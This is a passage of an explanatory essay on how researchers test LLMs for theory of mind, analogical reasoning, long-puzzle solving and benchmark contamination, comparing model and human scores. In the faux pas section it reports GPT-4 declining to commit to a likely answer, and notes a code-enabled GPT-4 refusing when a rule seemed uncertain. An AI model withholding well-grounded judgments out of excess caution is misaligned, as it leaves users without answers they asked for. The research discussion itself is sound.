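The models of 2023 still had a real weakness. Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's changes systematically to Kosinski's stories and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both right only 18.8 percent of the time when the container was transparent. Random guessing between the two foods would have been right half the time, so the models were biased towards the food named on the label.

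Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the cause by spelling out, one at a time, the steps that a reader normally fills in. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with a label that says "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. They ran 14 such stories 20 times each. GPT-4's accuracy depended on what they added:

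- With no addition, it was right 20 percent of the time.
- Stating that anyone could see inside the container made no difference.
- When Anna also looked at the container after reading the label, accuracy rose to 40 percent.
- When she looked at it and recognised what was inside, accuracy rose to 90 percent. GPT-3.5 reached only 54 percent.

Two further versions were controls. GPT-4 was right 27 percent of the time when Anna recognised what the *label* said, so the extra words between "jam" and the question were not the main cause of the improvement. It was right 56 percent of the time when she "visualised" the contents, so mentioning her mental life was not enough either. GPT-4 apparently did not infer that somebody who looks at a transparent container knows what is in it.

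Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, interpret this as a gap in the models' knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs, since a model that learns from text has never seen a transparent bag. Kosinski made a similar suggestion about transparency. The results fit this explanation poorly. If GPT-4's problem had been the meaning of "transparent", telling it that anyone could see inside should have helped.

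Pi and colleagues are more cautious. They think the models were doing more than matching patterns, because the added sentences did not make the stories any more like the familiar ones. But they also say that inferring what someone knows from what they can see is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. If so, the sentence that helped GPT-4 succeed also supplied part of the reasoning that the test was supposed to measure.

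### The faux pas test

Strachan and colleagues used the altered stories in a side experiment. Their main study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2-70B with 250 people on five tests, with about 50 people taking each. Every model took each test in 15 separate chats, and the researchers scored its answers by the existing rules for scoring people. The table compares the models' results with people's.

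| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | level | level | level |
| Irony | better | worse | worse |
| Hints and indirect requests | better | level | worse |
| Strange stories (for example, misdirection) | better | level | worse |
| Faux pas | worse | much worse | better |

People and models all scored near the maximum on the ordinary false-belief stories, but the task may not be equally hard for both. Strachan and colleagues point out that it is difficult for people because they must set aside what they themselves know. A model that has no point of view of its own may not need to do this.

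Keller and Eisenmann report the objection that these published tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. But Strachan and colleagues had also written new items with the same logic, and GPT-4 did about equally well on old and new ones. The model was therefore probably not repeating memorised answers, though it could still have learned the general pattern. On a test that Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task.

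A faux pas is a remark that hurts somebody because the speaker does not know something. In one story, Jill has moved into a new house and just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the official answer is no.

GPT-4 recognised that the remark was hurtful. Asked about Lisa's knowledge, however, it usually answered that the story did not give enough information, which is literally true. Of 349 responses from the two GPT models, only two were that the speaker had known. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

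- The models could not work out what the speaker knew.
- They could think of several possibilities but could not rank them.
- They could identify the likeliest one but were too cautious to commit to it.

To decide between these explanations, the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 now answered every item correctly, and GPT-3.5 improved too. This supported the third explanation, but every story in the test contains a faux pas, so a model can get full marks by always answering that the speaker did not know. This could also explain Llama 2's near-perfect score on the original test.

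The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions, and gave them to the models and to 900 new participants. The speaker's words suggested ignorance in one version, knowledge in another and neither in the third. People and GPT-4 both answered differently depending on the version. Llama 2 did not distinguish the neutral version from the one in which the speaker seemed to know, and it found an offensive remark in every story. GPT-4 found such a remark in 15 percent of the neutral stories, close to the 19 percent for people.

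The original scores were therefore misleading about both models. Llama 2 had beaten people on a test where the same answer was always right, while GPT-4 had lost marks for declining to guess. GPT-4 was still unsure more often than people were, in 42 of 90 answers about neutral stories compared with 28 of 303. Strachan and colleagues suggest that training against made-up facts may have taught GPT models this caution, whereas people dislike social uncertainty and try to resolve it. A neutral story gives no grounds for either answer, so it is hard to call GPT-4's hesitation a mistake.

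### Matching the answers or the method

Ullman's last conclusion is that even if a future model passed every version of the test, one could doubt that it has theory of mind and still trust the test for children. He argues that we can ignore "have a nice day" from a recorded message, though it would be rude to ignore it from a person, because we know something about what produced the words. Similarly, we know that a model takes in vastly more text than a child, and we have reason to think that its structure is different. The more general argument, that a system's origin is evidence about its abilities, comes up again in the 2026 dispute over human-level AI.

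A test can be valid for children without being valid for models, which offers a way out of Kosinski's dilemma. But a sceptic who accepts no score as evidence of theory of mind has to say what else would count. The obvious candidate is evidence of how the model reaches its answers.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, make this distinction explicit. Suppose that a person observes an action A and infers the mental state M behind it by a procedure f. A model gets a description of the same action and arrives at M′ by a procedure f′:

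- for the person, M = f(A)
- for the model, M′ = f′(A)

The model matches human behaviour if it gives the same answers as people (M′ = M), and matches human computation if it reaches them in the same way (f′ = f). Matching the computation guarantees matching answers, but a model can give the same answers using a different computation. A stronger claim is that f works like a theory, meaning that people have an internal model of how mental states lead to actions and use it to work backwards from an action to the most likely mental state.

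The mirror test illustrates how passing the same test can mean different things for a child and a machine. An animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks at its reflection, and touching the forehead counts as self-recognition. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would also pass. This would not show that the robot recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

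Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because the two sides judge different things. Studies that credit models with theory of mind mostly show that the models' answers match people's, while critics use altered stories to argue that the models reach those answers in a different way. Both can be right, and one 2023 study supplied both kinds of evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues gave 11 models tests that 7- to 10-year-olds also took, and some models outperformed the children. But Keller and Eisenmann note that large models such as GPT-4 sometimes failed when the researchers reworded or altered a story about what one character thinks another believes.

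The distinction is useful, but it is questionable to require that a machine match human computation. Researchers disagree about how people attribute mental states to others. People may use a theory, imagine making the decision themselves, or link visible cues directly to mental states. If they rely on imagination, a machine with an excellent theory of other minds would fail the requirement, and failing it for that reason would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. Their own criterion, how general the machine's method is, seems better, and altered stories can help to apply it, provided that people are tested on them too.

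### A general mechanism for outdated information

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the method directly. They worked mainly with the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some of the analysis in Gemma-2-27B-it. Their problems came in three kinds:

- **Beliefs.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
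- **Photographs.** Somebody photographs the truck on Elm Avenue, and Bob then moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Computer code.** A program copies a list and then changes the original. What is in the copy?

In each case, something still reflects the old situation after the world has changed. In the matched versions, nothing is out of date, because Alice watches the move, the photographer arrives after it, or the program gives the same list a second name instead of copying it.

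Language models contain attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers took one head's output from one problem, inserted it while the model was working on the matched problem, and measured how much the model's preference between the two possible answers shifted:

effect of a head = preference for the predicted answer after the swap − preference for it before the swap

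In Qwen, one group of heads in the middle layers signalled whether the belief, photograph or copy no longer matched the current state of the world. A largely separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. The middle group was much the same for all three kinds of problem. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with those for code and 0.76 with those for photographs, where 1 would be a perfect match.

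The signal also worked when the researchers moved it from one kind of problem to another. When they took the signal from photograph problems and added it while the model was answering belief problems, it shifted the answers slightly more than the signal from belief problems did. The signal from code had 75 percent of the effect. Transfer was weaker in other directions. On photograph problems, for instance, the signal from code had only 23 percent of the effect of the signal from photograph problems.

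The finding counts against simple memorisation, because there would be no reason for a model that had only memorised stories about people looking in the wrong place to use the same heads for computer code. It also suggests a possible difference from people. The right temporoparietal junction, a region of the human brain, responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs. Many neuroscientists take this as a sign that the brain has dedicated machinery for thinking about minds.

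Using a general mechanism does not by itself disqualify a model, since children may also depend partly on a general ability. In 1990, Deborah Zaitchik found that preschoolers had trouble with the photograph task, as they do with false beliefs. The simplicity of the models' task is a more serious limitation. Sahin and colleagues used only three story templates, with one belief to track and two possible answers. They did not test whether the same heads can track who believes what when several characters disagree, and they did not rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs.

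A general detector of mismatches might also explain the error with the transparent bag, since the label conflicts with the contents whether or not Sam can see them. This is a guess, because Sahin and colleagues did not use Ullman's stories.

### Newer models

The published results on Ullman's alterations come mainly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they reveal little about the models of 2026. Later studies used other stories, including 2025 work by Sclar and colleagues, cited by Sahin and colleagues, that generated stories in which people enter, leave, talk and move objects in varied sequences. On the hardest of these, GPT-4o was right 9 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B never. Sclar and colleagues were searching for stories that models get wrong, so the figures show that such stories exist but not how common they are.

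Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, adapted the same framework but reversed the task by having the test-taker *produce* a belief, by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make a character believe that a clock is still in the cupboard, the test-taker can let them see it there, send them out and then move it. Some tasks involved beliefs about another character's beliefs.

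GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat people. On false beliefs, it did about equally well when it only had to answer questions about a finished story. Its success still depended more on the setting, such as a hotel or a military base, than people's did.

The human baseline came from 40 online participants who had first passed two simple versions of the task. They were probably better at it than a random sample, so a weak comparison group does not explain GPT-5's lead. However, people dragged objects around a screen while the models worked with text, and either format could have made the task easier.

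People and all six models did worse at producing false beliefs than true ones. Researchers can easily interpret this shared weakness in two ways because, as Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) observe in *ToM4AI 2026*, cognitive scientists treat a human bias as a clue to how the mind works, whereas engineers treat a machine's bias as a fault to correct. GPT-5's score makes it hard to argue that language models cannot reason about false beliefs at all. How it reasons about them is less clear, since the best evidence about mechanisms comes from two much older models on much simpler stories.

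## Reasoning: altered alphabets, long puzzles and errors people share

To tell whether a test-taker is reasoning or remembering, researchers can alter a familiar problem until memory no longer helps. Ullman did this with stories about mistaken beliefs but did not test people on the altered stories. In a dispute over analogies that began the same year, both sides tested people but still disagreed about what the scores meant.

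The problems are letter-string analogies, which Douglas Hofstadter proposed as a simple setting for studying how people notice similarities. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m, following the rule that the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The answer i j k e also follows a rule, so the "correct" answer is the one the researchers think follows the more abstract rule.

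Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such problems to 57 undergraduates and to davinci-003 (which they call GPT-3), the model from the earlier disputes. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), they report that the model did better overall. On the simplest problems, its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. They concluded that the model had developed an ability to reason by analogy without direct training on the task.

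Damian Hodel and Jevin West suspected that GPT-3 had learned from similar problems on the internet. In *Response* (2023), they used a made-up alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and moved letters two places instead of one. If x y l k changes to x y l b, then t n j r should change to t n j a. GPT-3 had little success with these problems, while Hodel and West reported that people's scores stayed high.

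Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with 263 people and three GPT models. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made others from symbols. The harder problems also changed the form of the string, for example by using numbers instead of letters or reversing the order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ordinary and altered alphabets.

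| Changes of form | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

The near tie between people and GPT-3 in the second row is not a like-for-like comparison, because GPT-3's score leaves out the symbol problems.

With no change of form, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse, especially with symbols. Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models often lack the robustness of human analogy-making. That is a reasonable reading of the first row, but the difference between people and models is smaller in the other rows. People's accuracy also dropped substantially when a problem combined symbols with one change of form. If a drop on unfamiliar symbols shows that a model's reasoning is fragile, then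 people's reasoning on those problems is fragile too.

The human baseline also changed between studies. On the simplest original problems, Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better than Webb's students, while GPT-3 scored about the same. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) puts the GPT models' accuracy in Lewis and Mitchell's study at about 60 percent on the ordinary alphabet, somewhat below the adults', so GPT-3 scored higher than Webb's students but lower than Lewis and Mitchell's participants.

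### Is counting part of the analogy?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled alphabets test something besides analogy. A model has to work out the position of each letter to move one or two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, and language models were known to count badly. Webb and colleagues used Hodel and West's alphabet to test 99 people on problems with steps of one place and 97 others on problems with steps of two.

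GPT-4 on its own did significantly worse than people. A version that could write and run short programs did about as well as people, and it mostly used the programs to look up the positions of letters, without being told to. Many of GPT-4's mistakes also resembled human ones. Forty-six percent followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39 percent of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

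The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to count, however. The researchers told the plain version to give only the answer, whereas the version with code could write out its reasoning at length and usually did. When the code version declined to answer because the rule seemed uncertain, they reran it until it answered. Some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning or the extra attempts.

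In these problems, counting is needed to find the rule as well as to apply it, because nobody can see that a letter has moved two places without locating it first. In general, though, counting is separate from the ability that the test is supposed to measure, since somebody who loses their place in a strange alphabet can still be good at seeing likenesses. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people have to count too. It may trouble them less because they can look back at the alphabet on the screen.

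Lewis and Mitchell had also checked whether the models could name the next or previous letter in a new alphabet, and the models usually could. Their difficulty may have been in combining several of these steps without room to write out the working. Printing a number beside each letter, for both people and models, would be a cleaner way to take counting out of the test.

Letting GPT-4 run code gives it help that people did not have. This unequal standard is justified, as is reading a model's probabilities, when the aim is to test whether GPT-4 can identify and transfer a rule, provided that the code only does the counting. The results cannot show that GPT-4 matches people without that help.

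Lewis and Mitchell also report a result that counting does not easily explain. In a digit matrix, the test-taker fills in the blank in a grid of numbers that follow a pattern. With the blank in its usual place, the bottom right, GPT-4 got 81.0 percent right and people 71.5 percent. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank, GPT-4 fell to 47.7 percent, while people scored 77.1 percent. GPT-4 could say where the blank was, so it had not misunderstood the layout. A different auxiliary factor may explain the drop, since a model that produces text from left to right can fill in a final blank just by continuing the pattern. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models, which counts against the idea that GPT-4 needed familiar characters.

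At least one newer model solves the scrambled alphabet almost perfectly. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 problems each in the format that Webb and colleagues had used:

| Model | Steps of one place | Steps of two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
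| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Long and colleagues tested no new people. They compared five models with the human score from Webb's experiment, which was 51.5 percent for steps of two places. Four of the models beat that score, but it is a modest standard. The participants saw one worked example and were paid three dollars for at most ten minutes. The score is also hard to reconcile with Hodel and West's report that people did well on the same problems.

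GPT-5.4's result shows that the failures of 2023 did not reflect a permanent limit of language models. It is weaker evidence of a general ability, because all the problems use one alphabet that has been public for years, and some models may have trained on it. Success also varied across the six kinds of problem. In problems with steps of two places, Qwen3.8-27B repaired a sequence containing one wrong letter only 3 percent of the time.

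### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A team at Apple made problems longer instead of stranger. Some of its members had earlier shown that irrelevant details in school mathematics problems mislead models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made harder one piece at a time:

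- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. With *n* of each colour, this takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
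- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks, taking only the top block of a stack each time.

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves), but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves). It collapsed on much shorter solutions in the other puzzles, at about four checkers of each colour (24 moves) and three pairs of actors and agents (11 moves).

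Three further findings suggested that length alone did not explain the collapse. As the puzzles approached the critical size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of their allowance left. Giving them a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly helped. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, yet made more than 100 correct moves with ten. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

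The puzzle experiments compare models only with one another, so they cannot show that people would have succeeded where the models failed.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, was the best-known rebuttal. The psychologist Gary Marcus dismissed it as a joke full of errors in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, and Lawsen later corrected a calculation in it, but some of the rebuttal's points are sound.

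Lawsen argued that the models had run into limits on output. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten. The final answer alone therefore needs roughly

tokens ≈ 10 × (2ⁿ − 1)

A limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13 (about 82,000). Shojaee and colleagues had tested larger towers, and they removed everything above 12 disks from the revised paper. But eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain the collapse there. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models stop early to keep their answers short, an explanation that had appeared in one model's output. Shojaee and colleagues answered that with eight disks the first illegal move usually came at around move 40 of 255. This is good evidence that the models were making mistakes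 and not just shortening their answers.

The objection about River Crossing is stronger. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, and a model that correctly said so would have scored zero. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the use of unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases too, saying that six pairs need a bigger boat, which changes the nature of the puzzle. The objection does not apply to the failures with three pairs, because that puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

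The scoring of Blocks World had a smaller flaw. The instructions asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any solution that worked. Finding the shortest is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have put effort into meeting a requirement that was not scored.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that this would be like letting a student use software in a calculus exam meant to test understanding. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are also common online, so a model could have remembered one.

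This reply is partly fair, but it is hard to reconcile with their own experiment. If models fail even when they are given the method, finding the method cannot be the whole difficulty. In Firestone's terms, a model may have the competence to solve the puzzle and still perform badly when it must carry out hundreds of steps.

### What small errors do to a long solution

Ten disks need 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. Suppose that a test-taker gets each move right with probability *p*, that mistakes are independent of one another, and that any mistake ruins the solution. Then

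P(perfect solution) = *p* raised to the number of moves

With 99.9 percent accuracy per move, this is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36 percent. The sum is the same for a person and a machine. Because every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, the chance of a perfect solution soon drops away:

| Disks | Moves | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
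| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | under 0.01% |

A test-taker whose reasoning never changes can therefore go from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing when the puzzle grows by a few disks, so a sharp drop in the score does not by itself show that reasoning has broken down.

The calculation does not fully explain Claude's results, though. Claude solved fewer than 80 percent of the seven-disk puzzles. If its accuracy per move had stayed constant, it would have solved up to 64 percent of the eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none.

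Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the simple formula fits the accuracy of real models poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies build up inside a model as a task gets longer, and that an answer goes wrong when the largest of them crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable quantities: *r*, a rate of internal noise, and *q*, the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, it reduces to

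accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r* × *c*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. Accuracy stays close to 100 percent for a while and then falls steeply. For example, if a model has a 36 percent chance of getting through 1,023 moves, this version gives it a 99.9 percent chance of getting through 255, whereas the simple formula gives 77 percent. Applied to Claude, it turns 80 percent at seven disks into 33 percent at eight. That is steeper than the simple formula predicts but still well above the actual score.

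Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they labeled the disks at random so that a model could not reproduce a memorized solution, and the prompt gave an exact rule for which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed, roughly along the predicted curve. The formula failed completely in one case, ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths.

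Raju and Netrapalli's result makes accumulated error a serious alternative to failed reasoning as an explanation for the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out one version of this idea by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and the collapse still occurred. But the inaccuracies that Raju and Netrapalli describe arise before the model chooses a word, so removing the randomness would not remove them.

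None of these papers measured how often people make a wrong move, and that rate would depend heavily on the conditions. Someone with a real tower can see where the disks are and put one back after a mistake. The models had to keep track of the disks in text, and one illegal move invalidated the whole solution. A closer human equivalent would be writing out all 1,023 moves with no tower to look at.

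### "People fail too"

The lack of a human baseline became one of the main objections to the Apple paper. Marcus, who welcomed the paper, concedes in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that many people make mistakes with eight disks. He quotes Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, who denied arguing that people have no limits. Mirzadeh said that the models' written reasoning, and their failure to benefit from being given a method, showed that their process was not logical.

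Marcus's main reply in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* is that human failure does not excuse machine failure. He argues that we invented computers to do repetitive calculation without errors, and that we have every right to expect machines to do things we cannot. A calculator that failed to carry the one would be useless, even if many people make the same mistake. Conventional programs have solved the Tower of Hanoi since 1957.

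This supports a claim about reliability. Anyone deciding whether to let a model run a long procedure unsupervised should compare it with the best available alternative, which may be a conventional program, even though people would do worse than the model. It also supports Marcus's view that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a computer's precision. For these purposes, what we want from machines justifies holding them to a higher standard than people.

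Errors on long puzzles do not support the claim that the models are unable to reason. If a person's mistake at move 40 does not show that the person cannot reason, a model's mistake at move 40 does not show it either, unless the two mistakes differ in some other way. A double standard arises when someone moves from "this is too unreliable to use" to "this is not really reasoning", because the question has changed but the stricter standard has been kept.

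Marcus identifies a relevant difference. People often fail because they run out of memory, and a system with gigabytes of memory should not fail for that reason. But a model can have the whole text available and still use it inaccurately, and if Raju and Netrapalli are right, models have a limitation of their own that gets worse with length. Mirzadeh's point about the ready-made method would also be stronger with a human comparison, because people given written instructions for a thousand moves might not do much better than people who already know the trick.

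Pointing out that people fail too can show that a mistake doesn't prove a model lacks an ability, but it isn't evidence that the model has the ability. Only testing both people and models can show whether their failures are alike. A person who loses track after 200 moves, for example, has not failed in the same way as a model that breaks the rules after four.

### Long puzzles after 2025

Later work confirms that much of the difficulty lay in carrying out the moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that completed more than a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi, enough for 20 disks, without a mistake. The system splits the work into small steps, makes separate model calls for each, and takes votes on the answers. If each call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong and errors are independent, at least two out of three calls will be wrong about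 three times in a million.

The software around the model helps by keeping track of the disks' positions between calls, as a real tower does for a person. The result is therefore good evidence that language models can carry out very long procedures with suitable support, but not that a model could write out a million correct moves in one go.

Voting only works if the model is usually right. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave several models the best strategy for each puzzle and asked for one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and evenly spread. In Checker Jumping, models almost never got most moves wrong, but on a few moves a model was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the wrong answer. With voting, GPT-5.2 always succeeded with 14 checkers of each colour, never with 15, and 96 percent of the time with 16.

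Different models struggled with largely different moves, so moves that are hard for every model don't fully explain the errors. When Pushkin and Abbé had the models work out eight moves ahead and compared the overlapping predictions, GPT-5.2 solved 80 percent of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour. Each of these puzzles takes 323 moves, whereas accuracy in the Apple study had collapsed at about 24. However, GPT-5.2 worked under much more favourable conditions because it had the strategy and made each decision in a fresh call.

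Without such support, newer models' accuracy still collapses, but on harder puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 percent of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70 percent. Both did well on River Crossing, which the models of 2025 had failed at three pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, all six models passed the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth.

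Utsho and colleagues assume that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, so they take a sudden collapse as a sign that the models rely on rules of thumb. Yet they also use the simple formula for accumulated errors and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. By that formula, a sound reasoner with a small, steady error rate would fail their test. They did not test people, who might fail it too.

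### When beliefs interfere with logic

Researchers did measure people and models on the same tasks for one common reasoning error, judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, and to reject a valid one when they do not. One such invalid argument is "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, because dogs also need water and are not flowers.

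*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compares people and models on three tasks. On simple questions about whether one statement follows from another, both were fairly reliable, and the content made only a modest difference. On syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion like the one about roses, the believability of the conclusion biased both people and models.

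The remaining task was the Wason selection task, which psychologists have used for more than 50 years. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it, but most people overlook the 7. They do much better when the rule is realistic, for instance when they must decide whose age or drink to check to make sure that anyone drinking beer is over 18. The models also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

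In this case, evidence supports the argument that people fail too. A critic who takes a model's failure with the abstract cards as proof that it cannot reason would have to say the same of most people. Sensitivity to content alone does not distinguish models from people either, because both showed it.

The shared bias does not show that people and models reason in the same way. Models learn from text that people wrote, and they could have picked up the human pattern of errors from it. A familiar conclusion is also a more probable string of words, which could make a language model more likely to accept it through a process with no close human equivalent. Hu, Sosa and Ullman's distinction between matching people's answers and matching the computation behind them applies to wrong answers as much as to right ones.

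The bias supports a claim that a model imitates human judgment, but it counts against a claim that the model can check logical arguments, because the standard there is validity and not what people usually say. All the models in the study predate reasoning models, so the results do not show how strong the bias is in the models of 2026.

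## Memorized answers and studied answers

People who doubt that a model can reason often say that it has memorized the answers. This can mean several things, which we can illustrate with one school problem from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624.

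- **Recalling the answer.** Somebody who has seen the problem and its solution can say "624" without doing any arithmetic, but has nothing to offer if the letters grow to five pages.
- **Recalling the method.** Somebody who remembers to multiply pages, friends, letters per week and weeks can cope with new numbers. Five-page letters to three friends make 5 × 3 × 2 × 52 = 1,560 pages.
- **Applying the method to a new case.** Suppose that one of the two friends moves in next door halfway through the year and James stops writing to her. Multiplying all the numbers no longer works. The solver has to split the year into 26 weeks of 12 pages and 26 weeks of 6, which makes 468.

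The answer "624" does not show which of these a test-taker can do. Ullman imagines a machine that gets 5 × 5 right but 213 × 261 wrong because it has stored answers and no method for multiplying. A large enough store of answers could hide the lack of a method for a long time, which is the idea behind the lookup-table argument in the 2026 dispute over human-level AI.

### Detecting contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It happens easily because developers collect text from the web, where researchers publish their tests, often with the answers. Developers can search their data for long runs of words that also appear in a test and delete the matches, but this misses paraphrases. Outsiders usually cannot see the data, so they have to look for indirect signs.

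One sign that a model has memorized answers is that it scores lower on questions that appeared after its training data ended. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of GPT-4, which did very well on programming problems from before its 2021 cutoff and much worse on later ones. This is strong evidence only if the later problems were no harder.

Another sign is that the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the test text, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Researchers can measure this by adding up log probabilities, as in the grammar studies, and dividing the total by the number of characters so that they can compare questions of different lengths. A high value suggests that the model trained on the text but doesn't prove it, because some text is predictable simply because it is ordinary.

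The most direct check is to write a new test that matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write new problems without help from any language model, using three old problems as a guide to style and difficulty. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. The team also dropped some problems to match the size of the answers in GSM8K, because models do worse with large numbers. The remaining 1,205 of 2,108 problems became GSM1k.

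People took both versions of the test, which is unusual in this field. Fourteen people who had not written any of the problems solved as many as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Separately, 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected by chance. Fourteen people are too few to detect a small difference in difficulty, but two models with training data older than GSM8K also each scored about the same on both tests.

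Some models, especially in the Phi and Mistral families, did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems. The leading models of 2024, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even the affected models had learned more than memorized answers. Phi-2 did 6 percent worse but still solved over half of the new problems, which it could not have seen.

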